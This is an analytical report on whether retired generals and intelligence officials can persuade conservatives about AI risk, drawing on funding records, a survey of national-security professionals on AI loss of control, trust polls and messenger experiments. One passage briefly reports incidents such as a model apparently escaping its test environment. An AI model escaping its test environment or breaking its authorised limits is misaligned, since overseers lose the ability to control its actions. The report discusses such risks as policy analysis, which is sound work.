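The industry's side is not much more open about its funding. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, an industry-backed group planning a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, does not have to name its donors either. OpenAI and the defence contractors also employ former officials, so if that discredits a cause, it discredits theirs too. AI safety groups are therefore not unusual in these respects, but this doesn't show that either side's messengers are independent.

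The best evidence of independence is what people did before the funding began. Trump's first administration, in which Pottinger and Feith served, began the chip controls years before ARI existed. Beall's history is more mixed, because he has had a professional stake in AI risk for some years but also gave up a career selling technology to the military. After the Pentagon he ran a cloud programme for the defence industry at Amazon, and he co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risks for the State Department. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reports that he also launched a political committee on AI safety.

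The organisations say that donors do not control them. The Institute for Security and Technology, for instance, says in its *Intellectual Independence Policy* that it accepts money only from donors who do not try to influence its research. Such policies may well stop a donor from rewriting a report, but they do not address selection, which probably has a larger effect. Donors can decide which former officials get a press office, a lobbyist and a dinner with a senator without trying to change any official's opinions.

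### Does disclosure make people less persuasive?

Audiences never learn about some ties. The Intercept (2020) reported that many of the pundits who praised Trump's January 2020 decision to kill the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani had undisclosed links to the defence industry. The commentators it discussed included retired generals. Viewers would presumably have discounted their opinions if they had known about the links.

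No experiment appears to have tested this for retired officers. A good one would have people read a general's article and tell a random subset of them that the general advises an AI company.

The closest study, described in War on the Rocks, showed more than 1,000 people a short biography of a retired senior officer and asked them to rate the officer's trustworthiness and expertise. In one version the officer went on to do non-partisan research, and in the other the officer endorsed candidates and commented on partisan cable networks. The experiment varied the officer's politics, not financial interests, and people can think less of a speaker and still accept the argument.

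Two other experiments studied persuasion, though not with officers. *When Do Sources Persuade* used an invented news outlet, varying how credible it seemed and, separately, the political slant of the opinion articles people read. In *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie studied whether naming a credible group behind a ballot-measure advertisement helps it overcome opinions people already hold, and concluded that such advertisements persuade less when people have already heard the arguments. If that is also true of AI, the names under a letter may matter less to a senator who has heard both sides than to a voter who is new to the subject.

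## Do national-security professionals think humans could lose control of AI?

Former officials who speak in public may not share their colleagues' private views. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports what 111 national-security professionals told the Institute for Security and Technology in confidence. Most saw a serious chance that people will lose control of AI within ten years, but more ranked deliberate misuse among the top threats.

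### Who answered

The institute wrote the questions with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of expert predictions. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, and each could claim $150. Most filled in an online form designed to take 30 to 50 minutes, while 16 answered in an interview.

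Of the 111 respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Among those with government service, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence agencies. The group included retired major generals and lieutenant generals, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many or separate former officials from serving ones. The survey therefore describes the profession the messengers come from, but cannot show whether retired generals differ from others in it.

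Respondents answered most questions by choosing from a list, ranking options or giving a rating, and some by giving a number, such as a year or a probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the questions but do not print the questionnaire, so some of the exact wording is unknown.

### How likely is a loss of control?

| Event or limit | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
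| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people | Before 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or more; 26% said 10% or more |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | Most said less than 1% |
| Highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI | None given | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The median estimate of the chance of losing control was 33%, but respondents disagreed sharply. A quarter put the chance at 15% or less, a quarter put it at 75% or more, and the answers clustered at the two ends. One part of the profession seems to think a loss of control is likely, while another seems to think it is possible but unlikely.

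The Institute for Security and Technology has not always described this result correctly. In its press release, it wrote that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In fact, half of them gave a probability of 33% or higher. At the launch event, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili went further and said respondents were "very confident" it would happen (quoted in Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). A median probability of one in three does not support that. The headline on DiMolfetta's news story, that dozens of officials see at least a 10% chance, was more accurate.

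The estimates for a catastrophe are much lower, although that question covers a longer period. This makes sense because either outcome could happen without the other. People could lose control of an AI system without anyone dying, and a terrorist group could kill ten million people with a pathogen designed with help from an AI system still under human control. Since 87% of respondents gave loss of control at least a 10% chance and only 26% gave a catastrophe that much, most probably think the first could happen without the second.

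Definitions also matter when comparing these officials with other experts. *AI and the Future of National Security* defines a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. An MIT-led study of 272 AI experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a much lower bar, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Those experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Because the bar was lower, their more alarming numbers don't show that AI experts are more worried than national-security professionals.

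It is also unclear what respondents thought "outside human control" meant. The press release describes the question as being about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents saw those words, an AI agent that escaped from a test for a few days would not count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses the term for AI models that break their authorised limits so badly that a human operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicted that this would most likely happen gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions.

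Several respondents described something similar. One worried about not knowing which tasks people had handed to AI and "what human skills atrophied" as a result. People could lose control this way without any misalignment, by giving more and more decisions to obedient systems until nobody could take them back. Other respondents did mention systems with misaligned objectives, so the 33% includes both concerns.

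Respondents' median best guess was 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field, and 2038 for superintelligence, though twenty people said AI would never reach superintelligence. 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, and 39% were sceptical. A few objected to the whole discussion, including one who wrote that neither human-level AI nor superintelligence was a useful idea for making policy.

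### More risk than they would accept

The institute's most quoted result compares each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the highest risk they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of everyone who took the survey. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The 61% includes 45% who chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The other 16% chose the same range for both, so their risk estimate could be slightly below their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that most experts think the risk already exceeds their personal threshold.

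Respondents can also think the risk is higher than they would accept without expecting a disaster. The most common estimate of the risk was between 1% and 5%, and the most common limit was below 1%. Someone who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe and would accept 0.5% is one of the 61%. That is reasonable, since even a 2% chance of ten million deaths is terrible. But the 61% figure reflects respondents' low tolerance for risk at least as much as their estimates of it.

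### Misuse comes first

Respondents also ranked the three greatest threats AI poses to US national security. Most (72%) included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied for third at 39% each.

This order fits the testimony of Pottinger and Feith, who told Congress mainly about what China could do with AI. It fits less well with the median of 33%, because someone who sees a one-in-three chance of permanently losing control of AI might well put that first. Respondents may have ranked misuse higher because it was already happening when they took the survey, while a loss of control was still a forecast. The wording may also have mattered, since "gradually ceding agency" sounds like a slow social change and someone who fears a sudden escape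 might not have picked it. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which may have favored the threats near the top of the list.

Even so, 39% is high given how few of the former officials' letters and articles are about loss of control, so concern about it may be more common in the profession than its public statements suggest. Most respondents who wrote about the subject in their own words thought their colleagues did not take it seriously enough.

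When it came to military uses of AI, respondents were most concerned that it would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can follow, which 62% put in their top three concerns. Fully autonomous lethal weapons ranked second, and the danger that adversaries' AI would erode America's technological lead ranked third. A majority, 54%, expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, while 7% expected AI to make it less likely.

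### Speed, safety and limits on military AI

Respondents were almost evenly split on whether to prioritise speed or safety, with 38% wanting a balance, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. The gap between safety and speed is only about three people, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues read it as a slight tilt towards caution. The gap is wider among strong preferences, with 12% of respondents strongly prioritising safety and 2% speed.

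Official policy is far from that balance. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Only 10% of respondents wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

They agreed much more about specific limits, especially on nuclear weapons.

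| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not control nuclear command and communications on its own | 89% |
| AI does not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| AI does not carry out cyber operations on its own | 67% |
| AI does not escalate military operations on its own | 65% |
| AI does not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
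| No use of AI for mass surveillance | 52% |

The two limits Anthropic refused to give up in its dispute with the Pentagon are at the bottom of this list, though both still have majority support. The public seems stricter than the professionals about lethal force. ITIF (2026), the think tank that commissioned the February poll about that dispute, found that 79% of American adults want a human to make the final decision every time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the officials were choosing from a list which limits they would propose. Some officials may also see uses for autonomous weapons that the public has not considered, such as defence against missiles or drone swarms that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

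Most respondents (61%) thought the United States should pursue arms-control agreements on AI weapons, and 10% were opposed. But when they rated approaches to preventing an AI catastrophe, they considered international coordination the least effective and testing and evaluating AI models the most effective.

The press release reported that 93% favoured "mandatory regulations" on AI's cybersecurity risks, but only 42 people answered that question, and the 93% includes everyone who favoured any kind of standard. As Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, they disagreed about which kind. About a quarter chose mandatory federal requirements for all sectors, 31% wanted separate standards for each sector, and 36% preferred a mixture.

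### Whom the sample leaves out

More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Their answers are therefore better informed, but a poor guide to what a typical colonel or diplomat thinks. Someone who finds talk of AI risk overblown is less likely to go into AI policy, or to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who care about the subject. The foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias, but a larger sample reduces random error, not the bias that comes from overrepresenting one group.

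Bias in who responded would have to be very large to account for all the concern about losing control. Even if all 239 people who were invited but did not complete the survey would have put the chance of losing control below 10%, more than a quarter of the 350 people invited would still have put it at 10% or higher, provided that nearly everyone who took part answered that question. The survey is good evidence that many experienced officials take loss of control seriously, but weak evidence of the exact share.

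Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report their respondents' expertise, government service and use of AI, but not their party or political views, so the survey provides no evidence about conservatives in particular. The people who see a 75% chance of losing control could be mostly Democrats, mostly Republicans or an even mix. An advocate can tell a Republican senator that national-security professionals are worried, but can't use this survey to show that Republican professionals are.

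The Future of Life Institute, which funded the project and was a partner in it, also had an interest in the subject. It released the Superintelligence Statement eight days after the two organisations announced the project. They said at the time that they wanted to learn how officials see a "catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, 2025). This helps explain why the survey has so many questions about the most extreme risks.

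It is less clear that the sponsor affected the answers. Respondents put misuse first and had little confidence in international coordination, which any worldwide ban would need. At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, asked for talks with China, more use of the president's existing powers, and better AI tools for poorly funded defenders such as water utilities, but not for a ban. Any slant is more visible in the institute's descriptions of the results, because most of its mistakes make the findings sound more alarming.

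### What happened after the survey closed

The survey began shortly after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and ended six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute published a report on another incident on 4 August, and two days later WIRED reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment.

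Tkeshelashvili said she was sure these incidents would have influenced the results. They would probably have raised the estimates for loss of control, but it is unclear by how much. Even before them, none of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended limits online. About 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. The institute discussed the findings with people from industry, government and research in October (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*), but it does not seem to have asked the questions again.

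### Shanahan and Reiner on testing before racing

Retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan wrote the foreword with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They mainly advise AI companies to put money into testing their systems before spending more on the race to make them more capable. They want the capacity for this testing to exist both inside and outside government. Beall had asked Congress for something similar a year earlier.

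Respondents disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered, and about what form it would take. Shanahan and Reiner argue that good testing could settle the disagreement, and that a company that releases models faster without such testing will find out who was right only after something has gone wrong. Many respondents also complained that the government has no independent way to check what AI companies say about their models.

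Shanahan was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, according to CMIST's *National Security AI in Practice* (2026). The foreword says the Pentagon's early AI work showed that algorithms fail where the data is messiest, the testing is weakest and the stakes are highest. This first-hand knowledge of unreliable systems supports the call for testing, even if AI never develops goals of its own.

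Other parts of the argument are weaker. Shanahan and Reiner infer that AI companies are more uncertain about control than they have publicly admitted. But the survey asked national-security professionals, few of whom build AI models, so their disagreement is weak evidence of what the companies know. Testing can show that a system is dangerous, but it may not settle the matter, because a system that passes every test might still behave differently once people rely on it for real work.

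In the foreword, Shanahan and Reiner borrow an idea from Andrew Marshall, a Pentagon strategist who advised looking for lasting advantages over a rival instead of matching its every move. They suggest that the ability to test AI properly could be such an advantage. A reader who cares mainly about beating China could accept this without believing that AI might escape human control.

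## Do conservatives trust retired officers and intelligence officials?

Republicans trust the military far more than Democrats do, so a retired general like Shanahan has an advantage when speaking to them about AI. But their trust has risen and fallen depending on who is president, and it may not extend to retired officers who criticise a president Republicans support. Former CIA directors probably have a harder time, partly because of a letter that 51 former intelligence officials signed in October 2020.

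### What makes a source believable

The classic experiment on source credibility is Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), which gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written an article about atomic submarines, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, the share of students who moved towards the article's view, minus the share who moved away, was 23 percentage points for credible sources and about 7 for less credible ones. Four weeks later the gap had almost disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

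Speakers are more persuasive if the audience thinks they know the subject, tell the truth and belong to the audience's group. They are also more persuasive when they argue against their apparent interest.

Persuasion depends on the expertise an audience sees in a speaker, which may be more than the speaker has. Few voters will ask whether a general who commanded tanks knows how developers train an AI model, and they may well believe the general about misalignment as readily as about drones. A former CIA director can seem even better informed, because people assume the director has seen secrets, though those secrets may have nothing to do with AI.

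Generals do better than intelligence officials on **honesty**. *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese, 2026) reports that 78% of Americans in a 2025 survey said veterans put the country's interests ahead of their own personal or partisan ones. Intelligence officers spend their careers keeping secrets and sometimes deceiving people, so listeners have more reason to wonder what they are leaving out. In 2013, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, but leaked documents soon showed that it did.

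**Shared identity** varies more between individuals than between the two professions. Dees chaired Ben Carson's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination for a time, and Pottinger and Feith worked for Trump. Mullen published an article in The Atlantic in June 2020 condemning Trump's use of force against protesters near the White House. Republicans who remember that article may see him more as an opponent than as an admiral. This is awkward for people worried about misalignment, because Mullen signed the call to ban superintelligence, while Dees, Pottinger and Feith wrote mainly about control of suppliers and competition with China.

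Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) tested the effect of **arguing against one's interest** in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Students read an argument for either more or less power for courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when arguing for less power, but was very persuasive when arguing for more.

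By this logic, a general is most believable when asking for limits on military AI, because people expect generals to want more weapons. A former CIA director would also gain credibility by opposing AI surveillance, but would gain little by warning about China. But whether a position is surprising depends on what the audience already thinks of the speaker. When Hayden backed Anthropic against Hegseth, a reader who knew him only as a retired Air Force general could have found it striking, while one who knew him as a critic of Trump would have expected it.

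### Republicans' confidence in the military

In June 2026, 88% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 61% of independents and 42% of Democrats, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). Republicans rated the military above all 16 other institutions in the survey. 29% of them had that much confidence in large technology companies, 23% in higher education and 10% in newspapers.

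Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from company executives and professors, and reach the public through journalists. Republicans rate the military about 60 points higher than any of the institutions that these executives, professors and journalists belong to. These are opinions about institutions, however, and a Republican who dislikes universities may still respect a particular computer scientist.

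The Reagan Institute, part of the foundation that runs Ronald Reagan's presidential library, has asked a similar question since 2018. Its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) found that the military was still the most trusted institution, but the share of people expressing a great deal of confidence in it had fallen from 70% in 2018 to 41%, the lowest since the survey began (Seck, *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*, 2026). The table's 2026 party figures come from Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Confidence In U.S. Military Declines Amid Iran Conflict* (2026), and the earlier ones from the Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025). Gallup's older party figures come from Navy Times' *poll says confidence in us military lowest in 25 years* (2023) and The Washington Times (2023).

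| Poll | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2020 | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Gallup, June 2023 | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| Gallup, June 2026 | 88% | 42% | 61% |
| Reagan Institute, November 2018 | 87% | 59% | 70% |
| Reagan Institute, November 2024 | 56% | 47% | 51% |
| Reagan Institute, autumn 2025 | 67% | 33% | 49% |
| Reagan Institute, November 2026 | 58% | 30% | 41% |

The Gallup rows combine "a great deal" and "quite a lot", while the Reagan Institute rows count only "a great deal". This is why their 2026 figures for Republicans look so different. In Gallup's poll, 59% of Republicans chose "a great deal", almost the same as the Reagan Institute's figure, and another 29% chose "quite a lot".

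Republicans' confidence has changed a lot in eight years. In the Reagan Institute's surveys, the share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence fell from 87% in 2018 to 48% in 2023, rose to 67% in 2025 and dropped again during the war with Iran.

Much of this depends on who is president. The 2024 increase came after Trump's election victory and mainly from his supporters, while Democrats' confidence stayed level, according to *New Poll Shows Boost of Confidence in Military Driven by Republicans* (2024). Trump had not yet taken office, so Republicans were responding to who would command the military rather than to anything it had done under him. Over the following year, strong confidence rose by 13 points among Trump voters and fell by 17 among Harris voters.

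Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* describes the same pattern across institutions, in which Americans' confidence now varies with who holds power. The parties also have different complaints about the military. Some Republicans criticised its diversity efforts under Biden. Democrats have pointed to the firing of senior officers under Trump, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to RealClearPolling's *Hegseth Plan To Refocus Army Near Home Popular, Appetite for Intervention Persists*.

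Republicans who express confidence in the military in 2026 polls are partly judging a military that Trump and Hegseth lead. A retired officer who supports their policy can draw on that confidence, but one who tells Congress that the Pentagon is mishandling AI may not be able to, because listeners have to choose between the officer and the people now in charge.

In 2025, 71% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement had a great deal of confidence in the military, compared with 57% of other Republicans. The gap was much wider on the Iran war. Newsradio WFLA Orlando reported that in November 2026, 86% of MAGA Republicans supported military action, compared with only 51% of other Republicans. Non-MAGA Republicans might therefore be more willing to listen to a retired general who questions how the administration uses AI in war.

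### Veterans are not the same as the military

Neither Gallup nor the Reagan Institute includes retired generals and admirals in its list of institutions. On the closest question, asked in June 2026, Gallup found that 70% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in "military veterans".

| Confidence in June 2026 | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 88% | 61% | 42% |
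| Military veterans | 84% | 69% | 61% |

Republicans and Democrats are 46 points apart in their ratings of the military but only 23 points apart in their ratings of veterans. The gap is smaller for veterans almost entirely because Democrats rate them higher than the military. Democrats seem to distinguish the people who served from the institution that Trump now commands, while Republicans rate the two about equally. If the public sees retired officers the way it sees other veterans, retirement makes them more credible to Democrats without making them less credible to Republicans.

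That assumption is doubtful. Most veterans never came close to the rank of general, and many people answering the question will have thought of a relative or a neighbour rather than someone who appears on cable news or signs letters to Congress. Maese also notes that people generally rate groups more favourably than the institutions those groups belong to.

When Gallup asked separately about veterans in politics, 91% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of trust that someone who had served would do a good job in office (Maese). Entering politics evidently does not in itself damage a veteran's reputation. But the question did not name a party, so each respondent could imagine a veteran they would vote for.

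Confidence in veterans is also higher among older people, at 79% for those aged 55 and over and 57% for those under 35. Advocates who rely on generals will probably do best with older conservatives.

### What happens when officers take sides

Many Americans already doubt that the military stays out of politics. In a 2022 Reagan Institute survey, respondents in both parties said perceived politicisation had lowered their trust in the military, largely for different reasons, Navy Times reported. In 2025, only 38% of respondents had a great deal of confidence that the military would act in a professional and nonpolitical way.

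Retired officers have contributed to this by endorsing candidates. In 2016 the retired general John Allen spoke for Hillary Clinton at the Democratic convention, and Michael Flynn, a retired lieutenant general, led chants against her at the Republican one. In September 2020 Trump's campaign published a letter of support from 235 retired senior officers. Almost 500 former national-security officials, including 22 retired four-star officers, backed Biden. In May 2021 a group called Flag Officers 4 America published a letter from 124 retired generals and admirals who questioned whether the 2020 election had been fair. Conservatives who distrust a letter from one group of retired officers can easily find other officers who agree with them.

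In *Military Campaigns* (2012), Jim Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver tested whether military support wins votes for a candidate. In a survey experiment during that year's presidential race, they told some voters that most members of the military and veterans supported Barack Obama, told others that most supported Mitt Romney, and told a comparison group nothing. The news about Obama raised his support among independents by about nine percentage points. The news about Romney made little difference, probably because voters already assumed that the military leaned Republican.

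This fits the idea that surprising support persuades more, but the experiment is limited as evidence about AI. It concerned the military as a whole, and a letter signed by eight retired officers is weaker evidence of military support. The people who changed their minds were also independents, who have no party position to follow, so conservative Republicans may respond differently.

In *Danger Close* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Michael Robinson, an Army officer and political scientist, examined how political activity affects a retired officer's reputation. The experiment used two versions of a retired officer's biography, one non-partisan and one political. He found that people consider an officer less credible for working for the other party, but are much more forgiving of one who works for their own. An old endorsement would therefore make a retired general who wants to warn both parties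 about AI less credible to about half the audience.

People can also trust the military without deferring to it. Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport surveyed Americans in June 2019, during Trump's first term, for *No Right to Be Wrong*. Most respondents were comfortable with senior officers joining public debates about policy and thought politicians should largely follow military advice on using force. Republicans trust the military more than Democrats do, but they were less deferential to it in the survey, because Democrats hoped officers would restrain a president they disliked.

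Trump is president again, so Republicans may feel much the same way now. If they do, the 88% who have confidence in the military might not side with a retired general who disagrees with the White House about AI. A general who agrees with the White House would have an easier time but less to persuade anyone of.

### The Hunter Biden laptop letter

Neither Gallup's list of 17 institutions nor the Reagan Institute's 2025 list of seven includes the CIA or any other intelligence agency, so neither series can show whether Republicans trust a former CIA director as much as a retired general. There are good reasons to expect that they trust the director less. Relations between Trump's supporters and the agencies broke down during his first term, when the FBI investigated his campaign's links with Russia and several former intelligence chiefs became prominent critics. Republicans may think better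 of the agencies now that Trump's appointees run them, but this would not necessarily improve their opinion of earlier directors.

The most damaging episode began on 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, when the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Five days later, 51 former intelligence officials wrote in a public statement that the emails' appearance had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement, only suspicions based on experience. The signers included Hayden, Panetta, Clapper and John Brennan, another former CIA director.

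Politico's headline presented the suspicion as a claim that the story was Russian disinformation. Joe Biden then cited the statement in the final debate to dismiss the story. No evidence has emerged that Russia was behind it. The Washington Post and The New York Times authenticated some of the emails in 2022, and federal prosecutors used data from the laptop at Hunter Biden's 2024 trial on gun charges.

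House Republicans' findings about the letter's origins further damaged conservatives' trust. Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director who organised it, testified that a call from Antony Blinken, then a Biden campaign adviser, had prompted him to act, and that he had wanted to help Biden win. Blinken has said that he did not ask for the letter. The CIA's review board had cleared the text, but that did not mean the Agency agreed with it.

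On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the government to revoke any security clearances that the signers still held. Many were retired and had little use for one, but former officials who advise agencies or work for defence contractors often need a clearance. A president can therefore penalise former officials for a letter years after they sign it. This probably discourages people who still earn a living from classified work more than those who have fully retired, so the people willing to sign letters about AI would be more likely to be fully retired.

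After that episode, a conservative who sees former intelligence officials' names under a warning about AI can reasonably ask why this letter should be more reliable than the last one. The question applies especially to Hayden and Panetta, who both supported Anthropic in court in 2026. Retired officers in the same coalition who had no part in the episode may lose some of their own credibility by appearing beside them.

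Many of the 2020 signers had worked on Russian influence operations for decades, yet relying on that experience without evidence still misled them. Loss of control of AI is much further from what former officials know. If they warn about it on the strength of their careers, they are asking for more trust than the signers did, with less relevant experience to justify it.

Some letters of this kind could still be useful. The 2020 statement concerned a disputed fact, appeared just before an election and helped one candidate. In a letter calling for a change in the law on autonomous weapons, signers give readers reasons they can assess for themselves. Because the caveat disappeared in 2020, future signers could put what they do not know in the first paragraph. They could also say who approached them and, before publishing, recruit people who served in Trump's administrations.

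### Whom do Americans trust about AI?

Advocates of using military messengers sometimes cite a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Half of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% had that much confidence in the US military. No other group scored higher, and Facebook scored lowest.

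The survey is out of date, since it took place more than four years before ChatGPT came out and long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Also, its question was about who should build AI, and someone may trust the Army to build a safe drone without considering a retired general an authority on whether AI will escape human control.

A later survey by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave a similar ranking. It covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, including the United States. Respondents most trusted universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI, ahead of governments and companies. However, averages across 17 countries are weak evidence about American conservatives.

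More recent American figures suggest that the near-tie between professors and the military in 2018 would not hold among Republicans today. In Gallup's June 2026 poll, Republicans' confidence in the military was 65 points higher than their confidence in higher education. Among Democrats, confidence was eight points higher in higher education (50%) than in the military (42%). So a retired general is likely to be a better messenger than a professor for Republicans, and possibly a worse one for Democrats. This is an inference from general confidence, because Gallup's questions did not mention AI.

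Neither party has much confidence in the companies that build AI. Among adults, confidence in large technology companies has fallen from 32% in 2020 to 20%, and it is lower among Democrats, at 13%, than among Republicans. Former officials who now work for OpenAI or Anthropic therefore speak for an industry that most voters distrust, even if their earlier careers impress people.

Republicans may most resist a warning about AI when it criticizes the government. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Republicans usually favor regulation less than Democrats do, so their higher trust is probably another sign of confidence in Trump. A former official who argues that Washington is neglecting the dangers has to overcome that confidence, whereas many Democrats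 already agree.

A 2025 Reagan Institute poll came close to testing whether citing a military source changes views on AI. At first, 27% of respondents thought that putting more AI into military systems was a good idea, 24% thought it was a bad one and 47% said it was too soon to tell. Support rose to just under 40% when interviewers added that "military experts" say AI can provide an advantage over China. It rose by almost the same amount when they instead described human oversight of military AI, without citing any expert. The first increase may therefore have come from the mention of China rather than the experts, since no version of the question made the point about China without citing experts.

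## Do military messengers change conservative minds?

Military messengers may change some conservative minds, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from research on climate change, another danger that scientists have struggled to make conservatives take seriously. Researchers have shown people the same climate warning attributed to different speakers. Two teams concluded that military speakers made Republicans or conservatives more concerned, while a third found that citing the military weakened people's belief in human-caused climate change. In the experiment that best separates the speaker's effect from the message's, a scientist writing about national security was almost as effective as a soldier.

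### Military leaders and Republicans

The idea of testing military speakers came partly from an experiment, published in 2012, in which people who doubted climate change became angrier after reading that it threatened national security. The researchers suspected that the claim needed a more fitting speaker and called for tests that included one.

*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) reports such a test, run in July 2018 with 1,850 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of two appeals for energy efficiency and renewable energy. The security appeal warned that climate change would drive migration and might cause wars over land and water, and the environmental appeal warned of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires.

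Each version attributed the appeal to military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, climate scientists or unnamed "groups", and the rest of the text stayed the same. The table shows how Republicans' average answers changed when the appeal named its source, compared with the "groups" version.

| Appeal and question | Military leaders | Republican leaders | Democratic leaders | Climate scientists |
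|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security appeal: threat to national security (1–5) | +0.47 | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Security appeal: climate research is politically motivated (1–7) | −0.61 | −0.96 | −0.50 | −0.23 |
| Security appeal: human-caused climate change is a hoax (1–7) | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.29 | −0.06 |
| Security appeal: support for clean-energy laws (1–7) | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.20 | −0.22 |
| Environmental appeal: threat to the environment (1–5) | +0.17 | +0.50 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
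| Environmental appeal: human-caused climate change is a hoax (1–7) | +0.54 | −0.16 | +0.60 | +0.43 |
| Environmental appeal: support for clean-energy laws (1–7) | +0.16 | +0.51 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

In the best result for military messengers, Republicans rated the threat to national security at 2.56 out of 5 when military leaders made the security appeal, compared with 2.09 when the appeal had no specific source. That increase is meaningful if it isn't due to chance, but the average Republican rating was still below the middle of the scale.

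Republicans who read the security appeal from military leaders were also less inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax. But those who read the environmental appeal from the same leaders were more inclined to do so, by almost as much. Perhaps Republicans respect a general's opinion about security but resent it about the environment. Both changes could also be due to chance.

Most of the effects in the table could easily be zero, because the margins of error are about 0.4 to 0.5 points for questions on a five-point scale and about 0.7 to 0.8 for those on a seven-point scale. Bolsen and colleagues used a lenient standard of significance, a one-tailed test at the 10% level. They made 56 comparisons of Republicans' answers, covering seven questions, two appeals and four named sources. By the usual standard, a two-tailed test at 5%, only two of the 56 clearly pass and two more are borderline,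 while chance alone would produce about three.

The rise of 0.47 is one of the two clear passes. Bolsen and colleagues had predicted it, so it is stronger evidence than an unexpected result among 56 would be. But given the margin of error, the rise could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a full point.

### How many Republicans an experiment needs

The experiment has low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, even though it sounds large. If about half of each group agrees with a statement, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), where n is the number of people in each group.

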